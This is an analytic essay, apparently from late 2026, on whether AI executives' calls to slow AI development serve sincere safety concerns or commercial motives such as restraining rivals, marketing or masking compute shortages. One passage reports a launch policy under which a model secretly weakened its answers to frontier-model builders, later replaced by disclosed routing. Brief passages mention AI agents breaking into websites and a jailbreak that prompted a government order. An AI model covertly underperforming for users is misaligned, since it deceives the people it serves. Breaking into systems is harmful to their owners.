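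Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes, but not whether the rule is good. The Baptists may have been right about Sunday drinking. It is more useful to examine a rule's details, because the two groups want different ones. A Baptist would also want the bootleggers arrested. Similarly, someone who fears AI should want a rule to put the strictest limits on whoever has the most dangerous model, even if that is his own company.

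### Which rivals would be slowed

Start-ups are the victims named most often in the accusation, and the least convincing. Most of them do not train frontier models, and according to Quartz (2026), Amodei wants to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities from testing. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam has a better argument, about the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's summary, Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Those officials would have a lot of discretion, and the companies with the most lawyers are best placed to influence how they use it. Townhall adds that the experts would come from non-profits funded by Anthropic's investors. Sacks makes a similar complaint about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei names as a possible evaluator.

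Developers of open-weight models have more to fear. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. Any test of whether safeguards will hold would be much harder for an open model to pass, because users can strip the safeguards out and nobody can recall published weights. A company that keeps its model closed can watch how customers use it, cut off abusers and repair faults later. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller predicts that business users would end up paying for access to models run by companies like Anthropic.

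Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A free substitute that close behind limits what Anthropic and others can charge for their newest models, so restricting it would be worth far more to the leading companies than keeping out a ten-person start-up. This is probably the strongest version of the rivalry argument. But someone sincerely worried about safety would ask for the same test, because the features that make open weights a commercial threat also make a dangerous model more dangerous. The test's threshold could distinguish the two motives, since a rule that blocked open models weaker than the closed models already on sale would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

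The case is different for close competitors, because the law would bind them as well as Anthropic. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Suppose that companies A and B each need six months to build a new generation of models, and that A is three months ahead. The table shows the month in which each company finishes.

| Rule | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
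|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 6, B: 9 | A: 12, B: 15 |
| Both wait three months | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 9, B: 12 | A: 18, B: 21 |
| Only A waits three months | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 9, B: 9 | A: 18, B: 15 |

If both companies wait, A is still three months ahead after every generation, but if only A waits, it loses its lead after one cycle and is behind B after two. A leader that cares about its position should therefore accept a common rule and resist one that binds it alone. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is meant to reassure, but it also accurately describes the middle row, where both companies wait and A keeps its lead.

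The common rule helps A less than it seems to. The waiting period reduces the time that A alone has the newest generation from three months in every six to three in every nine, and A has to share the market for the other six. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* made a related point to investors before the company's share sale, that a slower development cycle could let rivals narrow Anthropic's lead.

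The table also uses the same build time for every generation. Amodei says that AI is speeding up the work of building AI. If so, A's lead should grow with each generation, because its better model helps it more, and a speed limit on every company would take away the leader's greatest advantage. A leader who believes in recursive self-improvement therefore has a commercial reason to oppose the limit, and the rivalry view best explains warnings from a leader who privately expects to be overtaken.

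The law's effect on rivals would depend on its wording. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes is much shorter than the period proposed for the law. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that condition, a follower that merely matched the leader's last model would not have to wait, and the law would work like the bottom row of the table. Someone trying to protect a lead would therefore leave the condition out.

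### Chip controls and China

Amodei openly wants to hold back Chinese developers. In the November essay he asks the United States to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. He also wants tougher measures against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that a longer lead would give American companies room to be careful. In the Oxford model of the race, the leading team takes more precautions when the runner-up is further behind, which supports his argument.

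The Chinese government described the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Beijing wants the chips, so it would object whatever Amodei's motives were, but its complaint has some logic. Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chips. From Beijing's point of view, he is asking China to slow down along with the country in the lead and also accept a shortage of chips.

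Anthropic would gain commercially from these measures, most obviously the one on distillation. Quartz reports that the company wrote to the Senate in June 2026, accusing the Chinese firm Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic. A competitor that copies Claude's abilities cheaply can undercut Claude, whether or not it threatens national security.

Still, the timing does not fit a strategy that changes with market position. Amodei argued for stricter chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. By that December, Anthropic had become the fourth most valuable private company in the world, as Chhabra, its head of national security, told the Senate in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Its policy on chips had hardly changed. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce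 Department used export controls to make Anthropic itself suspend access to its newest models for some weeks. Five months later, Amodei again asked for stricter controls on chips.

Miller thinks the controls have backfired, because Beijing responded to the first ones in 2022 by spending billions on its own chip industry. If he is right, the controls will not protect Anthropic for long.

### Do the calls follow market position?

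If rivalry explains the warnings, a company's public position should depend on whether it is ahead of its rivals or behind them. The clearest case is Elon Musk's. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk, who had incorporated xAI on 9 March, signed it. He announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

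A pause would have suited a new competitor well. It would have barely affected xAI, which had no model to pause, while OpenAI would have lost half a year. However, Musk had been warning about AI since before he helped to found OpenAI, and many of the other signatories were academics with no AI company to protect. The letter had sincere supporters, and Musk may have been one of them. He did not treat his fear of AI as a reason to stay out of the business, and neither did Altman or Amodei.

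Altman's record fits the rivalry view fairly well at first. In May 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, he suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Two years later, when competitors were much closer, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By the autumn of 2026 he wanted limits again, although Karpf thought Anthropic was by then beating OpenAI "at its own game". A simple rule that only the leading companies want regulation cannot explain this last change.

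The kind of limit each company asked for might explain this. A ceiling like OpenAI's suits the company in second place, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop while the others caught up. A speed limit for everyone would keep the companies in the same order, which suits the leader. If Karpf was right that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, each company asked for the limit that served its interests. But Amodei also wants to block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities, and that rule would affect the leader first. The companies were also only a few months apart, so nobody drafting a law in 2026 could know which would be ahead when it took effect.

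| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | Public stance | Does self-interest explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ahead or level | Wants a legal speed limit and chip controls | Largely |
| OpenAI | Level or just behind | Wants a ceiling, raised in steps | Largely |
| Google DeepMind | Level in some fields | Hassabis supports pacing and a regulator | Partly |
| xAI | Behind | Musk backed pacing but named no policy | Poorly |
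| Meta | Behind, with open models | Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown | Yes |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to the developers | Huang opposes chip controls | Yes |

Meta and Nvidia have the most obvious commercial reasons to oppose restrictions on AI. A limit on the speed of development would keep Meta behind its rivals, and testing could hurt its open models. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* describes a year of lobbying by Meta executive Dina Powell McCormick and reports that people who know the company consider it far more aggressive in seeking influence in Washington than many of its peers. Nvidia earns money from every company in the race and loses sales whenever the government restricts exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires*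 (2026) reports that two House committees interviewed him in private on 1 December 2026, and that a senior Democrat then raised questions about Nvidia's compliance with the export rules.

Musk's position in 2026 doesn't fit this view well. A common slowdown would keep xAI behind the leaders, so if this view were right, he should have sided with Zuckerberg. Instead he agreed with Amodei in three words. He may have meant it, but it committed him to nothing. Google's motives are also unclear. Its leaders support pacing while it keeps releasing models, which either a sincere company or a merely competitive one would do in a race.

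Even a perfect match between companies' rank and their warnings would not prove that they warn in order to slow their rivals. The company with the most capable models is the first to see what they can do. If those models are frightening, the leader should be frightened first and warn about them before its followers have seen the same thing. Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI between 2023, when Anthropic was behind, and 2026, when it was ahead. A rival would attribute this to a change in his interests, and he attributes it to a change in the models, but both changed at about the same time.

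The critics have financial interests too. Sacks has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would rather not pay for audits. These investors may be sincere when they call for open competition, but they would also make money from it, so Yandle's pair of motives applies to them as much as to Amodei.

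## The view that warnings of danger sell the product

A warning can help a company sell its product even if no law follows. When Anthropic or OpenAI tells the public that a future model might escape human control, it also implies that the model will be extraordinarily capable, because a weak one could not escape. People would probably doubt this claim in an advertisement, but it is easier to believe when it sounds like an admission of risk.

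### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts the sellers' claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) applies the idea to systems that can never do what their makers promise, such as software sold as able to read emotions from faces. Campaigners who warn that this software will expose people's private feelings concede that it can read them. Sharma therefore wants campaigners to ask first whether the system works at all.

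Vinsel was criticising critics, but Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, direct a similar argument at the industry in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which KQED's programme *Close All Tabs* discusses in an episode about the "AI hype machine". They argue that boosters, who expect AI to bring abundance, and doomers, who expect it to kill everyone, are selling the same thing, because both assume that machines are on their way to thinking. Bender and Hanna hold that language models string together plausible text without understanding it. In their view, talk of extinction advertises a machine that does not exist and distracts people from the harm AI companies already do to workers and the public.

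Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that companies can gain publicity, investment and influence over regulation from talk of existential risk. They also note that researchers who fear AI object to words like "criti-hype" being used in place of an argument about whether the danger is real. The objection is fair, because a warning can advertise a product's power and still be true, as when a fireworks maker warns that his rockets can take off a hand. Warnings could help sales whether or not the power is real, but Bender and Hanna's version of the view also requires the power to be largely imaginary, which became harder to maintain in 2026, after AI agents had broken into websites.

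The accusation is older than the current campaign. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites critics who thought Musk warned about AI to increase sales, and answers that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of this. The donation is decent evidence that he was worried, but he could still have found later that his warnings were good publicity. Companies also do not create the excitement alone. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied company websites, interviews with prominent technology figures and New York Times articles, and found that those figures and the press built up the hype about chatbots together.

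### Who hears the warning

Investors are the most obvious audience for these warnings. AI developers spend enormous sums on models that competitors soon match, so anyone buying their shares has to believe that later models will be worth far more than today's. A warning that AI may soon build its own successors supports that belief. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, selling shares at $83 after first proposing $70 to $78. Two months of public alarm had evidently not deterred investors, though nobody knows what they would have paid without it.

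Business customers want a model that is powerful but also behaves as intended. Warnings about hacking suit these customers best, because a bank that fears AI-driven attacks has a reason to buy AI that finds the holes in its software first. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's first pacing essay, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. Investors seem to have expected the warning to increase sales of security products, though from companies other than Amodei's.

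Talented researchers can choose between employers, and a company that takes the danger seriously offers them important work and a clear conscience, but the same message can also drive them away. Jacob Coxon, who previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

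Governments buy AI and also decide who may sell it. Officials who think AI will determine the balance of power have a reason to support American developers with contracts and chip controls. They have just as good a reason to want control of the technology themselves, so the sales pitch is most likely to backfire with governments.

### Ben Thompson on Anthropic

*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 Stratechery article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, gives the most detailed account of how safety claims serve one company's business. Thompson wrote it after Anthropic released Fable, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Two months before that release, Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public. Thompson sympathises with people who call such statements scaremongering for marketing, but he reaches a different conclusion.

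Thompson argues that if models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever owns the software people work in, so Anthropic has to replace that software or become a mere supplier to it. He expects Anthropic to restrict outside developers' direct access to its models and to call this a safety measure. In his view, Anthropic also needs records of real use, which are the best material for improving a model. With Fable, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's safeguards, and would not train on it.

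Anthropic also does not want to help its competitors. When it launched Fable, it said it would secretly weaken the model's answers to people building frontier models, because it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards. It later changed the policy so that Fable passes such requests to an older model and tells the user.

Thompson thinks these explanations work because Anthropic's people believe them. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each policy is also great for business, and compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and was often right. His account is therefore closer to motivated belief than to salesmanship, which is deliberate. He is less convincing when he infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, because a company can refuse to help its competitors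 without wanting them banned.

### GPT-2

Critics often begin the history of such warnings with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer and Anthropic customer, Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It called withholding the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

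OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy. When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had found that readers considered the model's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

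The episode brought OpenAI attention, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. But OpenAI had no product to sell that February, and its stated fears were specific and modest compared with the talk of extinction in 2026. The lack of misuse suggests that the alarm was exaggerated, though nine months is a short time and the delay may have helped a little. Even if the alarm was exaggerated, OpenAI may have sincerely misjudged the danger.

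### Launches, share sales and the calendar

Tech Trenches claims that every warning in 2026 came next to a product launch or a financing event. The table shows the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Launch or financing event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic calls Mythos too dangerous for the public | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 1 June | | Anthropic files confidentially for a share sale |
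| 4 June | *When AI builds itself*, co-written by Anthropic's Jack Clark | |
| 8 June | | OpenAI announces its own confidential filing |
| 12 September | Amodei's first pacing essay, endorsed by Altman | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
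| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's statement | The index provider MSCI adds Anthropic's shares at the close |

The dates of Anthropic's filings and autumn releases come from Tech Trenches, and the date of OpenAI's filing comes from Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

Chance would explain the timing of Amodei's essays well enough. They came ten days before one company event and eleven days after another. Between 1 September and 30 November, Anthropic released models twice, filed its S-1 and listed its shares, and 70 of the 91 days in that period fell within eleven days of at least one of those four events. A warning published on a random day had a 77 per cent chance of falling that close to an event, and two warnings on random days had a 59 per cent chance of both falling that close. Adding smaller releases to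 the table would make a match even more likely.

Timing also matters, because a sales campaign should come before the sale. The September essay fits this explanation. Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then planning to start marketing its shares as early as mid-October. The November essay mostly does not fit, because the company had already sold the shares and a higher price afterwards would mainly have benefited shareholders. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that holders of up to 303 million restricted securities might be free to sell from 15 December.

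To test whether warnings cluster around launches and funding rounds, a researcher would first decide how close the dates must be to count as a match and whether the warning has to come first. She would then list every public warning from each company over several years, including forgotten ones, along with every launch and funding round. Next, she would shift all the warnings by the same random number of days, repeat this thousands of times with new random numbers, and see how often the shifted dates produced at least as many matches as the real ones. Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison because its parent company can fund it from profits, so it has less need to impress new investors.

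Such a study should also include the dates of alarming events. Amodei's first essay came four days after Coxon resigned and after a series of attacks on websites by AI agents, so its timing fits his own explanation at least as well as the commercial one.

### How investors reacted

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares on 14 September, so investors reacted to the first essay by trading shares in other companies. Nvidia fell by about 3 per cent, and two funds that hold chipmakers' shares fell by 4.4 and 5.3 per cent. Meta and Alphabet were each up by around 2 per cent that morning, Reuters reports. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes the difference to which companies need AI spending to keep rising and which could profit from cutting it.

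If investors had taken the essay as an advertisement for AI, they should have bought shares in chipmakers. They sold instead, which makes more sense if some of them thought a slowdown might really happen. But the essay was not the only bad news that day, since oil cost over $100 a barrel and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. In CNA's *Tech stocks slide on AI slowdown talks*, the fund manager Peter Andersen calls the fall a knee-jerk reaction, while the analyst David Morrison wonders whether the chief executives were preparing for a cut in spending that was coming anyway. Meanwhile, Nvidia was reportedly discussing investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

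On 30 November investors could trade Anthropic's own shares, which closed 15.86 per cent higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) also reports that the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 per cent. The second essay may have contributed, but MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. The price had already risen about 11 per cent on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also mentions new "buy" recommendations from several brokers and bargain hunters buying after the price fell below $83.

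Anthropic's shares were volatile, and few were available to trade. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell as low as $73.85 six days later and closed at $121.04 on 3 December. A large one-day rise is not unusual for such a stock. Index buying does not guarantee a rise either. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100.

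Even a rise that clearly came from the essay could be explained in more than one way. CFi.CN suggests that Amodei's safety proposals eased some investors' worries about how carefully Anthropic develops its models. Those investors would have been attracted by caution rather than by the danger on which the sales argument depends. Chipmakers' shares make the evidence still harder to interpret, because they rose on 30 November, after a more detailed call for a slowdown than the one in September.

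### What a warning can cost

The US government's order of June 2026 is the best evidence that frightening people can be bad for business. After learning of a way to jailbreak Fable, officials barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, so Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. Anthropic protested that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Thompson remarks in Stratechery that a cynic might ask why a company would fight a government for doing what the company claims to want. A company that talks up danger to sell its models must also persuade officials that the models are safe enough to stay on sale, which Anthropic failed to do in June.

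Altman cited AI safety as a reason to delay selling OpenAI shares to the public, whereas the sales argument predicts that he would see danger as a good time to sell them. He told Fortune on 11 September that, with so much happening in AI safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was happy to wait while the company did what safety required.

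Altman was not giving up much by waiting, however. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing, partly because SpaceX's shares had tumbled after their own. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. Financial Express also quotes her saying that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. Safety may have been one reason for waiting, but OpenAI had others before Altman mentioned safety. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, which set a record.

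### Selling is not the same as slowing rivals

An investor who becomes convinced that AI will transform the economy can put money into Google, Nvidia or a new start-up as easily as into Anthropic. A company's warnings therefore help to finance its competitors, which is a serious drawback if it is trying to hold them back. This matters less if the company only wants to sell, because it does not need anyone else to slow down as long as its own share of the money keeps growing.

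The two motives should also produce different warnings. A company selling its own model has most to gain from describing that model's dangers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A company that wants to restrain competitors should warn about their models, as Amodei did in July 2023 when he told the Senate that the scaling of open models was going down "a very dangerous path". His 2026 essays contain both kinds of warning.

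## The view that they are running short of computing power or of returns on it

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). A company with too few chips can't give both its customers and its researchers all the computing power they want. If the shortage was going to delay its next model anyway, the company gives up little by promising to slow down.

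Critics make two different claims. One is that chips, memory, electricity or money are short, so progress would slow whatever the companies promised. The other is that scaling returns (how much more capable a model becomes for each increase in compute, data and money) have fallen, and each improvement now takes so much more compute that the companies want a respectable reason for smaller improvements. The claims imply different behavior, because a company short of chips should buy every chip it can get, while one that has lost faith in scaling should stop buying.

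### Who makes these claims

Matt Murphy, who led the venture fund Menlo Ventures' investment in Anthropic, thinks that a lack of compute is holding back the AI market. According to Inc. Russia, he estimates that models could improve 20 or 30 per cent more slowly without changing the economics of the companies that build them. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion on paper, so he has good reason to tell other investors that a slowdown would not matter. Outside critics, such as the one who attributed Anthropic's late training run to a lack of capacity, conclude that the warnings are an excuse, but Murphy does not.

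A September commentary on the Israeli site ynet comes closest to the claim about a respectable reason. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI were about to disclose their finances to the public and would have to explain why they were burning so much cash. A call for caution, it says, gave them a convenient way to make missed targets look responsible.

In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) think the companies are spending huge sums on "ever smaller relative improvements in capabilities" and would be better off if local opposition to data centres forced them to stop. They do not accuse anyone of pretending. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, sees a financial reason to slow down. She points out that most business customers do not use the newest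 models, so the companies could earn more by selling what they already have.

None of these critics cites an internal document or anyone who heard an executive give this reason, so their account of the companies' motive is conjecture. Public evidence can still show whether the companies were short of compute or of returns, and therefore whether they had anything to hide.

### The shortage of 2026

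The strain was visible by May. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three attempts to free up capacity that accidentally made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic took more than a month to fix one of these mistakes. These problems occurred even though the world's supply of AI computing had grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

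Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The company said this cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A company selling shares has a reason to tell investors that customers want more than it can supply, so its statements about scarcity are somewhat suspect. The outages and the expensive purchases are better evidence, because they damaged goodwill and cost the company money.

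Anthropic also found a new supplier in Musk, whose AI company could not make full use of its Colossus 1 data centre. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that between May and October Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the full capacity in December 2026.

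Tech Trenches reports that Amodei moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The run now begins just after the new machines arrive, which is compatible with a shortage, although Anthropic's contract with Microsoft began in November and the company could have given the training run priority over other work. The timing is also compatible with Anthropic's own explanation that it needed time to improve security and alignment.

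Memory chips were short too. In November, the chipmaker Qualcomm blamed its weak forecast to investors on a shortage of memory for smartphones, and AI servers also use memory. Electricity is a slower problem, because a data centre needs a grid connection. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that permits and lawsuits could delay power connections. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to MacCarthy and Klaus.

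The shortage did not affect every company that asked for a slowdown. Musk had enough spare capacity to rent out a data centre. According to Second Thoughts, Google has almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Google also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic. Yet both Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei in September. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has not published a prospectus.

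### The market fall of November

US shares lost $3.2 trillion on 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Al Mayadeen's *AI Stock Crash Wipes $3.2trln off Wall Street in One Day* (2026) reports that this was the largest one-day loss in dollars since the turn of the millennium, though there were larger percentage falls in 2008. The S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent, Nvidia by 9.3 per cent and the memory-chip maker Micron by 17 per cent.

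Democrats had won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio after campaigning against the rapid growth of data centres, and many investors feared that the winners would restrict them. The governor-elect of Texas had promised to halt new projects until lawmakers passed protections. IBTimes Australia's *Five Forces Behind Wall Street's $3 Trillion Tech Crash* also lists Qualcomm's forecast, rising interest rates, technical trading signals and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off.

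MacCarthy and Klaus think those doubts mattered more than the election. Three weeks earlier the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, then lost 17 per cent of its value. The Nasdaq Composite had already fallen by more than 500 points four times since mid-October, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). The election probably triggered a sell-off that nervous investors were ready to make.

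The crash cannot explain Amodei's first essay, which he published almost eight weeks before it. It could have influenced the second, because investors who dislike heavy spending might welcome a company that trains more slowly. Gartner's estimate concerns financial returns, whereas the claim about scaling returns requires the models themselves to be improving less. A model can become much more capable while its makers lose money on it.

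### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss changes as its developers use more compute. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure that OpenAI wants to use for its thresholds, so a lower loss also means better predictions. If developers divide compute as efficiently as possible between a larger model and more training, loss *L* falls with compute *C* roughly as follows:

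*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical model with a perplexity of ten that cost $100 million to train, if the price of compute stays the same.

| Compute | Training cost | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $100 million | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 10× | $1 billion | 2.05 | 7.8 |
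| 100× | $10 billion | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| 1,000× | $100 billion | 1.63 | 5.1 |

The first step costs an extra $900 million and lowers the loss by 0.25, while the last costs an extra $90 billion and lowers it by 0.20. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

Amodei co-wrote the paper, and he and Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic. They therefore knew about steeply diminishing returns before they started the company and cannot have been surprised by them in 2026.

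They went ahead because a model can become much more capable while its loss barely falls. Loss is an average over all the text, most of which is easy to predict, and the few words that decide whether a proof or a program works barely affect it. Small improvements also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes 90 per cent of the time.

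Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as a model four times its size but performed better, because they had trained it on more than four times as much text. They also estimated a minimum loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. In their formula, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above that minimum.

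Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference. It trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding success, such as writing a program that passes its tests. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, combined this with long reasoning before each answer. The 2020 formula covers neither technique, so a model can improve a lot while its pretraining loss hardly moves. The new techniques also have diminishing returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, steady gains in score required multiplying the compute.

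### Whether the gains have shrunk

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, the best score rose by only about 9 points a year.

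Scores on hard benchmarks also rose quickly. On the toughest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set in September 2026, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games that people can solve. The best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with its standard software.

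Critics are right that if developers multiply their compute every year and the index rises by the same number of points, each point takes more compute than the last. But the yearly gains had not shrunk through September 2026, which contradicts the claim that companies need an excuse for smaller gains.

Sceptics reply that some of the higher scores come from using more computing power on each answer. The clearest example is from December 2024, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on an older set of puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent at a cost the foundation first estimated at about $20 a puzzle. It needed 172 times as much compute to reach 87.5 per cent. A chart that shows only scores can therefore leave out a much faster rise in cost. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

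The reply is weaker over a longer period, because a new top score is expensive at first but the cost of matching it tends to fall sharply. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on that older test at 52 cents a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

Alberto thinks each method of improving models eventually levels off, but that another has so far taken over in time. He expects the whole series of methods to level off one day but gives no date. Outsiders cannot use public scores to rule out that this has begun, because the scores cover only released models and executives would see a disappointing training run months before anyone else.

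### What Anthropic has promised to buy

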